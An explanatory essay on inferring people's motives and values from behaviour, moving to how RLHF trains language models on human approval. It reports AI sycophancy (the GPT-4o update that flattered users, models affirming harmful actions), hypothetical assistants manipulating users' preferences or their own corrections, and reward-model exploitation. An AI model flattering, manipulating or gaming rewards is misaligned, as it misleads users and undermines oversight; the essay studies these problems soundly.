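An observer watching the man who hears his neighbour crying on the stairs might think that w, the weight he puts on her wellbeing, is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.2. As before, going out is worth 1 to him if w is 0.5 and −0.8 if it is 0.2, and staying inside is worth 0. With a β of 2, he goes out 88% of the time in the first case and 17% in the second. If he goes out, the observer's probability that w is 0.5 rises from 50% to 84% (0.88 / (0.88 + 0.17)).

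The answer also depends on how reliable the observer assumes the man to be. If β were 0.5, his choices would be much more random, and the same visit would raise the probability to only 61%.

### Recognising help and hindrance

People infer each other's motives all the time, and some cognitive scientists think they do it by inverse planning, which means assuming that others plan sensibly and working backwards from their actions to their goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed this account in *Action understanding as inverse planning* and tested it in three experiments with animated figures in simple mazes. They found that people's guesses about the figures' goals were approximately what rational inference of this kind would produce.

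Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, extended the idea to social goals. In their videos, a small figure tries to reach a flower or a tree. A large figure, which can push the small one and move boulders, either wants one of these objects for itself or has a social goal. In the second case, its reward is:

reward = ρ × expected reward of the small figure − cost of moving

This is vicarious reward with ρ in place of w. A positive ρ produces helping and a negative ρ produces hindering. Twenty adults watched 24 scenarios, stopping at four points in each to say what the large figure wanted. The researchers compared these answers with the predictions of inverse planning and of a model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the figures. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the adults' answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

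| Goal of the large figure | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Reach the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Help | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hinder | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The visual-cue model was slightly better than inverse planning at recognising simple goals, but it could rarely tell helping from hindering, even where people were sure. Helping can look like pushing someone, clearing a path or stepping aside, so no single movement identifies it. The cue model also transferred badly, with a correlation of only 0.42 with people's judgements in scenarios with a moving boulder after it was fitted to scenarios without one. Inverse planning agreed with people's favourite answer at the end of 23 of the 24 videos. Its figures may slightly overstate its accuracy, though, because the researchers chose ranges for some of its parameters that fitted these videos well.

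The model's disagreements with people are also informative. In one scenario, the large figure pushes the small one a single step towards the flower and then leaves for the tree. People saw this as help, but the model did not, because the small figure was almost there anyway and the large one could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues add that people often help with goals they think are hopeless, whereas a helper in their model needs some chance of success. The model would not easily explain why a man spends an hour looking for a stranger's ring when he is convinced that it is at the bottom of the lake.

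An observer also has to account for people who only want to look helpful. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg's *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* models a blue figure that places one weight on a red figure's success and another on red's belief that blue is helpful. The second weight resembles a wish for approval. In one scenario, blue picks up a box as if to clear red's path, then leaves it where it is, so red has to turn back and runs out of time. Participants generally recognised the pretence, and the model's inferences about blue's intentions correlated with theirs at 0.94. The correlations in two other experiments were 0.93 and 0.88.

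Participants distinguished blue's intentions from its effects. When they judged how responsible blue was for the outcome, they considered both what blue wanted and whether red would have done any better without it. An observer who infers motives from outcomes alone will therefore make mistakes that people avoid. For example, if a child who wants to help with the shopping makes it take twice as long, such an observer may conclude that she wants to get in the way.

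These experiments show that the models capture how people interpret simple social scenes, but they do not establish whether people judge each other's motives correctly in ordinary life, where there are far more possible motives than reaching a flower or a tree, helping, and hindering.

### Telling sympathy, fairness and approval apart

Suppose an observer wants to know why Lena gives money away. He considers three explanations and initially gives each a probability of one third. She may care about the recipient (sympathy), dislike unequal outcomes as in Fehr and Schmidt's model (fairness), or want others to think well of her (approval). He then sees her make three choices. The likelihoods in this table are invented for the example.

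| | Sympathy | Fairness | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| *Likelihood of a gift in public* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Probability after the gift | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| *Likelihood of keeping everything in private* | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Probability after she keeps everything | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| *Likelihood of paying 20 cents in private to make a stranger richer than herself* | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
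| Probability after she pays | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.36 |

The observer learns nothing from the public gift, or from any number of gifts like it, because it is equally likely under all three explanations. If she gives for approval, she is much more likely to keep everything when the choice is private. Seeing her do so puts the three explanations in the ratio 0.2 : 0.2 : 0.9, which raises the probability of approval to 0.9 / 1.3, or about 0.69.

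After that choice, sympathy and fairness are equally likely, since both would normally have led her to share. To separate them, the observer needs a case where helping someone increases inequality. In the third choice, which Ana faced earlier, either both people get 4 dollars or Lena gives up 20 cents and the stranger gets 7 dollars. Someone who cares about the stranger will probably pay, someone who dislikes falling behind will probably refuse, and someone who wants approval has no reason to pay in private. If Lena pays, sympathy becomes seven times as likely as fairness. If she refuses, fairness becomes three times as likely as sympathy, and the probability of approval rises to 0.77.

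In practice, Lena probably has all three motives to some degree. The observer would then estimate a weight for each instead of picking one, but he would still need to see her make the same kinds of choices. He must also know what she believes about her situation. If she suspects a hidden camera, her "private" choices are further evidence about how she behaves in public.

### Why behaviour fits so many motives

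In this example, the observer knew how each motive would affect Lena's choices. With a real person, he has to infer this as well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour. The planner includes her skill at getting what she wants, her biases and her oversights. To explain her behaviour, the observer needs a planner p and a reward function R that together produce it.

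Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is very short, because one can always pick a planner that produces the observed behaviour and ignores the reward. Consider a woman who gives a tenth of her pay to a food bank every month. Each of these pairs predicts exactly what she does:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
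| Hungry people to eat | fairly sensibly |
| Hungry people to starve | fairly sensibly, but for the reverse of what she wants |
| Nothing | she would act the same way whatever she wanted |
| To do exactly what she does, for its own sake | perfectly, one step at a time |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | as badly as possible, one step at a time |

The second row reverses both the reward and the planner of the first, so the two rows predict the same behaviour. Watching her for longer will not refute the second row, however absurd it may sound. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, and all five pairs still fit.

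The difference matters once a machine acts on her behalf. An assistant that relied on the second row would try to empty the food bank. More generally, define regret as the gap between the best result she could have had, according to a given reward function, and the result the assistant gets for her. Whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

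Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate all of the woman's behaviour. The last three rows contain hardly any more than that, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. A program for the third row, for example, can list what she does in each situation and add an instruction to ignore the reward. The second row has only two more minus signs than the first, so simplicity can't distinguish her real motive from its opposite.

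They also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation in the first row is more complex than the last three. It has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, such as why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Her behaviour does not determine these details. People from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and one person may describe her own values differently depending on the order of the questions. The whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but only by building that answer into the language.

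The proof still allows people to learn what others want, and they do so every day, often reaching the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which motives are likely and what counts as sensible behaviour, and that these assumptions cannot come from observation alone. Some of them may be present very early in life. *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition* (Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues, 2013) combined experiments on ten-month-olds with a Bayesian model to study whether infants already judge others by the mental states behind their actions.

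It would be sensible to ask the woman why she gives, but her answer is also behaviour that the observer has to interpret. It helps only if the observer assumes that she mostly knows her reasons and tells the truth about them.

### Small errors in the model of choice

An observer who makes broadly the right assumptions can still get details wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the standard models of choice are much simpler than the real relation between what people prefer and what they do. They derive how far behaviour can depart from each model before the inferred reward becomes faulty.

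Some errors are harmless. If the observer assumes a β of 5 when the person's β is 10, he will think all her preferences are twice as strong as they are, but he will still rank her options correctly.

The same kind of error is more serious when β varies between situations. The imaginary participant in the prosocial learning task chose the better symbol less often for a stranger because she valued the stranger's money at 40% of her own. But someone who valued the stranger's money as much as her own and was less careful when choosing for the stranger, with a β of 2 instead of 5, would have the same choice probabilities.

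More data does not necessarily correct such mistakes. Suppose a man who never forgot to call his sister would call in 60% of weeks if he cared about her and 40% if he didn't. This man cares, but he forgets a quarter of the calls he means to make, so he calls in 45% of weeks. Two observers start out undecided about whether he cares, and only one of them knows that he forgets.

| Weeks observed | Calls | Probability that he cares, if the observer allows for forgetting | Probability that he cares, if the observer does not |
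|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 73% | 31% |
| 100 | 45 | 99% | 2% |

The second observer becomes increasingly confident of the wrong answer because he treats every missed call as a deliberate choice or a random slip, although the man's forgetfulness always biases his behaviour in the same direction. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research by Owain Evans and colleagues on this weakness. Repeated mistakes of the same kind will mislead an observer who assumes that mistakes are random.

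Another problem is that the strongest motives are often the hardest to measure from choices, because people hardly ever act against them. Under the softmax formula, the inferred difference in value between two options is ln(p / (1 − p)) / β, where p is the probability of choosing the better one. If β is 1, a parent who picks up her crying baby 99% of the time is inferred to value doing so 4.6 units more than ignoring him. At 99.9%, the difference is 6.9 units. An error of less than one percentage point in p can therefore raise the estimated strength of her motive by half.

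Better psychology would reduce these errors, but *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely free of them. It therefore matters whether an error in the choice model produces an error of similar size in the reward, which it clearly doesn't in the example of the sister.

### Drives as starting assumptions

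Knowledge of human drives might supply some of the assumptions that behaviour cannot. In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2017), Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay suggest that research on human values could begin with the motives people share with other mammals. They draw on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven basic emotional systems in mammalian brains, including care for the young, distress at separation and play. In their view, human values combine such motives with human intelligence and thousands of years of social and cultural history.

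Evidence from the brain could help rule out the reversed explanation, in which a person wants the opposite of what he pursues. If we know from brain research that hunger is unpleasant and food rewarding, then a man who eats when he is hungry is getting what he wants, and an explanation that reverses all of his rewards must be wrong. The mouse experiments on isolation provide similar evidence about company, because mice avoid places where researchers activate their isolation neurons. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns only what can be inferred from behaviour, so it doesn't exclude using this evidence. However, an observer must still assume that a particular brain signal represents something the person wants. Knowing that one thing is rewarding also rules out only a complete reversal. A person might plan well when she is hungry and badly when she is lonely, so an observer who knows that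 she finds food rewarding may still misjudge what she wants from friends.

A model of human drives could also improve the observer's starting probabilities. If he had begun with 0.6 for sympathy and 0.2 for each of the other motives, Lena's decision to keep everything in private would have left the probability of approval at 0.53 instead of 0.69. But those starting probabilities must come from evidence about people like her. A confident but false belief about human nature would distort his conclusions until he had seen a lot of her behaviour, and might distort them permanently if her choices could not distinguish between the motives.

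Armstrong and Mindermann are sceptical of a related approach that treats people's biases as sensible responses to the environments in which humans evolved. They object that it would work only if people roughly aimed to maximise their evolutionary fitness, which they do not. The objection applies less to drives, because the observer needs to know only the reward. As the example of the adoptive father showed, a reward for comforting a child can differ from evolutionary fitness.

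A more serious limit is that knowing people's drives reveals little about how people turn them into actions. Knowing that people want company does not explain why the woman in the earlier example declines every invitation. A list of mammalian motives is also least informative about approval and fairness, where human culture seems to matter most. Even if an assistant infers a motive perfectly, the person may prefer not to have it, so the assistant would need a further reason to serve it.

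### Learning how people weigh their values

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) starts from named values instead of drives. Its method first learns what each value means in a particular setting, then how much weight each person gives it.

In one example, a driver can go through the city centre or take the motorway. The centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If the driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability, the centre is worth 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 to her and the motorway −5.4. She therefore takes the motorway, although it is less efficient and efficiency matters more to her. An observer who inferred her priorities from this one trip would wrongly conclude that she cares more about sustainability.

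The method learns the scores from pairs of action sequences, each pair labelled with a number for how much better one sequence serves a given value than the other. A neural network learns rewards that reproduce these numbers. Inverse reinforcement learning then adjusts the weight on each value until a simulated agent with those weights behaves like the observed one.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulated worlds. In one, firefighters balance professional caution against saving as many people as possible. The learned weights were within about 0.002 of the true ones, and the resulting models predicted over 99% of the agents' preferences between pairs of action sequences.

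In the other, drivers cross a road network based on Shanghai's and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method matched the drivers' routes perfectly and predicted at least 95% of their preferences, but it sometimes got their values wrong. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The method estimated these weights as 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. Roads that save time in this network also tend to save fuel, so several sets of weights lead to the same routes. If the city built fast roads that used more fuel, an assistant with the wrong weights could send this driver on slower routes to save fuel, which she doesn't value. Sympathy and approval are similarly hard to separate in public, because a gift usually serves both.

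The method rules out the reversed explanation by assuming that people choose rationally according to their values and that nobody wants to make a value worse. The second assumption also rules out spite. The researchers built the simulated agents to satisfy these assumptions. The tests were also easier than real observation would be. The researchers used 10,000 comparisons for each value in the first world and 7,000 in the second, all with exact numbers, and they inferred the weights from the agents' complete decision rules instead of a sample of their actions. They report trying a similar method on real data, but only for single decisions, not sequences.

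The method also assumes that everyone in a society agrees on what each value means, and that needs and personal goals affect choices only when the values are tied. Many ordinary choices do not fit these assumptions. A driver may take a slow road because her mother lives on it, but the method would probably attribute her choice to a liking for comfortable rides.

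## Whether drives are the same thing as values

Suppose researchers solved these problems of inference and had a correct model of every human drive. It is tempting to think that an AI system with this model would know what people value. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People's values result from innate drives acting through learning in a society.
2. A correct model of the drives and the learning therefore recovers people's values.
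3. An AI system guided by that model would therefore be guided by what people value.

Sarma and Hay come close to the first premise when they describe human values as mammalian motives combined with intelligence and cultural history. That premise is hard to deny if "learning" covers everything that shapes a person's mind after birth. The second premise is more doubtful, partly because "what people value" can mean several things. Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, points out that people have various kinds of desires and preferences and, if they learn by reinforcement, reward functions too. An AI system could try to learn any of these, and they can conflict with each other.

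### Enjoying a rival's humiliation

Suppose Daniel and Marcus want the same promotion. Marcus forgets his lines in front of the whole company, and Daniel watches the recording three times. He enjoys it and wishes he didn't. Byrnes's hypothesised circuit would explain the enjoyment, since it produces a reward when someone who feels like an enemy to Daniel is miserable. An assistant that chose videos to maximise this reward would look for more footage of Marcus failing.

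The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this kind of conflict in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch the recording. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a first-order desire. If Daniel also wants a particular desire to move him to act, he has a second-order volition. Frankfurt's example is an addict who craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who may reason well about how to get what he wants but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. An assistant that considers only the strength of Daniel's drives treats him as a wanton, because it ignores which desires he wants to act on.

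A defender of the argument can reply that Daniel's wish has causes too. Perhaps he imagines what his friends would think of him, and a complete model would include this. Suppose the recording brings him a reward of 0.54 and the imagined disapproval subtracts 0.2. The total is 0.34, so the model correctly predicts that he will watch. But an assistant that maximises the total has a reason to talk him out of his shame, because that would raise the total to 0.54, while helping him lose his spite would lower it to 0. Daniel would rather lose his spite than his shame, and the total doesn't represent that preference.

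A better model would therefore have to include people's attitudes to their own desires, because these attitudes distinguish a drive from an endorsed value, which is something a person wants and, on reflection, approves of wanting. A model of drives can still help. As Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* notes, someone can want a thing without being aware of it. The model might reveal a spite that Daniel had never noticed, and he could then decide whether to resist it.

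However, always siding with the second-order desire would be a mistake. Frankfurt accepted that second-order volitions need not express a moral stance. If Huckleberry Finn had wished he cared less about Jim, an assistant that served this wish would have helped him betray a friend. Second-order desires can also conflict. Daniel, for example, may want to be both kind and ruthless enough to get promoted. In later articles, Frankfurt asked which of these higher-order desires a person identifies with wholeheartedly, and we could not learn that from a list of drives either.

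### Values that come from reasons

Reasoning can change what people value while their drives stay the same. Suppose a woman who loves dogs reads an argument that pigs suffer just as much, and stops eating pork. Bacon smells as good to her as before, and nobody has praised or scolded her. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and from concepts such as honesty or health, which both describe and evaluate. There is some evidence that correcting a belief can change a preference. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) report from their earlier research that students' preferences about education rested partly on mistaken folk theories, and changed when the students learned the theories were wrong.

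The defender can protect the claim that values come from drives and learning by counting reasoning as a kind of learning, and the wish for consistency that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues modelled as a kind of drive. But this makes the values much harder to recover. To predict whether the woman will give up pork, the model has to represent the argument about pigs and whether she will find it convincing, and neither can be inferred from her drives.

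A similar gap exists in artificial agents. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens the routines inside it that recognise and seek trash, and that the reward should not be interpreted as saying how good a clean room is. The essay is about trained neural networks, so it is only suggestive evidence about people. But the daughter who learned to keep peanuts out of the house could also have learned different standards from the same praise.

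Reward functions also rank outcomes that people may be unable to rank. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option to the other without valuing them equally. If she did value them equally, adding a hundred dollars to one would make her prefer it, and it probably wouldn't. A model that reduces everything to a single reward will still score one option higher, and an assistant that relies on the model may push her towards that option even though she has not chosen it.

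### The same drives in different societies

People with the same drives can hold different values. Suppose two girls with identical drives grow up in different societies, and both want their parents' approval. One learns that a good daughter stays nearby and looks after her family, and the other learns that she should make her own way. If each is offered a job abroad at 22, an assistant that has only a model of their drives cannot predict which of them would be proud to accept.

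Kanwal and Tran cite large international surveys in which values vary between generations and historical periods, in ways linked to economic security and stable institutions. They also cite research in which people across cultures organise their values around the same few dimensions, including security, achievement and benevolence. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) describe a similar mix of shared and varying elements in studies of what makes a life go well, where social connection matters widely but other ingredients depend on culture, stage of life and circumstances.

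None of this research establishes that the people compared had the same drives. The differences between generations are the best evidence that values can differ when drives don't, because innate drives are unlikely to change much between parents and children. These differences are consistent with the first premise, which already mentions society, but they mean that a model has to include what each person's society taught her, which is the part that matters for the two girls.

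### Explaining a value and justifying it

Suppose the model includes all this, and we can use it to correctly explain that a man distrusts foreigners because his father laughed approvingly whenever he mocked them. That explanation gives no one a reason to share his distrust or act on it, and hearing it might lead him to give up the distrust. An unflattering origin doesn't show that a value is wrong, either. His sister may have become honest to please the same father, and now see good reasons for honesty.

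Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related point about expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice. The theory covers how people should pursue what they prefer, provided their preferences are consistent in certain ways, but not what is worth preferring. The defender can answer that the argument is only about building a system guided by what people do value, regardless of what they ought to value. That reply is fair, but in making it the defender gives up the claim that a model of drives is enough to decide how the system should act, since someone still has to decide whether it should help the man avoid foreigners.

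### When the AI system changes the values it is learning

AI systems that people use every day become part of the society in which those people learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first he would rate seeing them at −100, but doing so turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. A system that maximises the total of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him if it has at least three steps. Over ten steps, his ratings add up to −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, but by his original standards the total would be −1,000.

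A correct model of drives and learning could make this worse. Information about how strongly Bob wants approval, and whose approval he wants, also lets the system work out how to make him want something else. The model would describe Bob correctly both before and after that change, so its accuracy would not stop the system from changing him.

Holding the system to a person's original preferences causes other problems. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. It then encourages those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The researchers compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and found that each one either led to undesirable influence or made the system too cautious. One of the cautious rules permits only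 behaviour that is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might have, which in many situations rules out almost everything except doing nothing.

Bob and Charlie are imaginary, but there is experimental evidence that online platforms affect people's attitudes. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The study doesn't separate the effect of Facebook's algorithms from the effects of everything else on the site.

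### What people would want on reflection

One reply to these objections is to replace people's actual preferences with those they would have if they knew more and thought longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" as an example, along with philosophical theories that appeal to an ideal observer. Such a system would try to work out that Daniel, after calm reflection, would not want to watch Marcus fail again. It would also allow for the woman's argument about pigs.

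This reply assumes that reflection has a single outcome. If Daniel would end up kinder after reading one book first and more ruthless after reading another first, someone has to choose the order. The reply also assumes we can tell reflection from manipulation, but Bob might say that the conspiracy theories opened his eyes. More information doesn't always help, either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would come to hate the life if he took it up. He could know this and still want to be a poet, so an assistant would have to choose between two well-informed versions of him.

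Kanwal and Tran try to make the idea more precise by limiting how an AI system may change people. One of their conditions is that a person, looking back at the end, should endorse what happened. Bob would pass, because by then he is a conspiracy theorist. They therefore add further conditions:

- The system must keep conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values within a set limit.
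- It must not shift her preferences too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed otherwise.
- It must not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The limit on how far preferences may shift would probably protect Bob, but someone has to set the limit and choose the baseline for measuring the shift. For a teaching system, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the pupil with one who has a human tutor. A baseline of no intervention would be unsuitable for an addict, whose preferences may need to change a lot. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that other sets of conditions are possible, and that alignment remains underdetermined until people decide which changes count as improvements.

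### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, as we expect a doctor to follow the standards of medicine and not just give patients whatever they ask for. For a general assistant, the standard is what a good assistant would do. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants. If they face a hard choice, such as whether to emigrate, it helps them understand the options without steering them. It gives their values priority over a passing request, lets those values develop without manipulating them, and respects other people.

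If Daniel angrily asks for help with a cruel post about Marcus, such an assistant might try to dissuade him, and it might refuse if the post would directly harm Marcus. It could do either even if Daniel fully endorsed his spite, which is an advantage over approaches based only on Daniel's own desires. The assistant would still need to learn what he wants to help him with anything else, so a model of drives could remain useful.

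The proposal assumes that people can agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate them, and expect this to be easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome. If people haven't agreed, they suggest using norms that people would agree to. If a system hardly affects anyone else, its users can choose their own standards. But somebody has to decide who has a stake, and working out what people would agree to raises some of the same difficulties as working out what they would want on reflection. Societies may also disagree about the assistant's role. In some, people might expect a good assistant to tell the daughter with the job offer to think of her parents.

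### Starting from drives and correcting the result

A more modest reply is that a model of drives provides only a first guess at people's values. The system then revises that guess as people explain themselves, object and change their minds.

For example, an assistant might begin 95% sure that Daniel is happy to enjoy Marcus's failures, because its model predicts that he will enjoy them. Daniel then says he wishes he didn't. If he would say this 80% of the time when he meant it and 20% of the time when he only wanted to sound decent, the assistant's confidence drops to 83%. Next he blocks all news about Marcus, which he would do 50% of the time if he meant it and 5% if he didn't, and its confidence falls to 32%. If the assistant had started out completely certain, neither piece of evidence would have changed its confidence, so this process can correct an error only if the starting assumptions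 allow for the possibility of that error.

The percentages for what Daniel would say and do are also assumptions. His behaviour alone cannot determine them, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave. The assistant must also have no incentive to influence the corrections it receives. Otherwise it could persuade Daniel that his spite is harmless and count his agreement as evidence.

Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that users should choose whether an assistant only follows instructions or helps them act on their higher-order goals. They call the second option "consented guidance" and distinguish it from a system that imposes its designers' idea of a good life. Daniel could then tell his assistant to keep Marcus out of his feed, even on days when Daniel asks to see him.

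Consent can also change. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. She may have changed her mind, or this may be the kind of lapse she wanted the assistant to prevent. A process that learns from her corrections needs a way to decide which instruction is the correction, and it can't use her appetite for fast food to decide, because that would be the same in both cases.

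## Human approval as a training signal for language models

Daniel's corrections change one assistant's picture of him. Companies that build language models also learn from people's reactions, but they gather reactions from many people and use them to change the model for everyone. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward is roughly how much people like an answer.

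### From comparisons to a reward

People often struggle to score an answer on its own but can say which of two they prefer. Developers therefore show raters pairs of answers to the same question and train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts two scores into a probability:

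P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The formula is the softmax from the canteen example with β = 1. Suppose a woman writes that she skipped her sister's birthday dinner because she was tired, and that her sister is now angry. Answer A tells her she was right to look after herself. Answer B says her sister was probably hurt and suggests calling her. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the formula predicts that 73% of raters will prefer A.

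Each real choice then adjusts the scores, and the adjustment is larger when the formula gave that choice a lower probability. If a rater picks A, the gap widens in proportion to 0.27, the probability that the formula gave to B, and if the rater picks B, it narrows in proportion to 0.73. If 60% of raters prefer A in the long run, the gap settles at ln(0.6 / 0.4), about 0.41.

In the next stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually include a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

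objective = average score − λ × divergence from the original model

The divergence measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to the ones that people compared, so without the penalty the language model may learn to give strange answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Similarly, the agent in *Value Internalization* walked in loops to collect rewards from errors in its internal model.

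Under this objective, the ideal model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(r/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original model gives answers A and B equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A. The trained model gives A 60% of the time if λ is 1, and 98% of the time if λ is 0.1. A modest preference among raters for comforting answers can therefore lead the model to give them almost every time.

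Approval is usually only one of several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first trains its models on examples of ideal answers, then applies reinforcement learning with signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight on each signal shapes how the model behaves.

### Training on approval and wanting approval

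Training a language model on human approval resembles approval-seeking in people in that favourable reactions make the behaviour that earned them more common. The reward model also does the same job as an internalised caregiver by predicting approval when nobody is there to give it.

A language model's reward is a number that developers use to update it during training. Byrnes points out in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* that there is no such reward when people use the finished model, except perhaps in occasional tests and thumbs-up ratings. A man who brings soup to his neighbour enjoys her thanks when she gives them, but a user's thanks are more text for the model to respond to. They change its later behaviour towards other people only if developers train on them.

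A training update that makes flattery more likely does not necessarily make the model want approval. The model may have learned to agree by habit, or to work out what each user wants to hear. It may also be imitating the flattery in its training text. In *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes argues that today's language models get most of their tendencies from imitating human text, and that reinforcement learning mainly favours some of these tendencies over others.

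A language model trained on human approval may learn to seek approval, or it may learn only a habit of agreeable phrasing. If a novelist tells the model that she despises praise and respects only harsh critics, an approval-seeking model should criticise her manuscript severely, even if it is good, while a model with the habit will keep praising it. Ratings from ordinary users can't distinguish the two, because most users reward both models for the same answers.

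### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was too eager to please. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

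The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If the two signals are weighted 0.8 and 0.2, the frank answer scores 0.4 higher overall. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 puts the flattering answer 0.2 ahead, so the model learns to flatter even though neither signal has changed.

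This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs ratings, a test that would have shown how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's checks failed to catch the new model's flattery. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it. Users' approval was therefore part of both the reward and the test. Such a test is bad at detecting flattery, since people tend to like flattery.

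OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users. Afterwards, the company said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat personality problems as reasons to hold back a model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it also promised to refine its training methods and build more guardrails for honesty. A 2025 post on the company's developer forum, also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes its admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

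### Advice about quarrels

To measure flattery, researchers need a standard other than the user's satisfaction. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 language models with human advisers. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment on how flattering advice affects people.

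Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Another set contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47% of these.

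However, that last percentage leaves out answers that neither clearly endorsed nor rejected the action. For a typical model, only about 1,430 answers remained, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of all the statements. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings hold when they also count implicit endorsement. The models included GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, which developers have since replaced, so the rates may not describe newer systems.

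The three experiments tested whether sycophantic answers affect people's judgement. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where the community had blamed the person asking, then read an answer that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the effect of sycophantic answers compared with non-sycophantic ones, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

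| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
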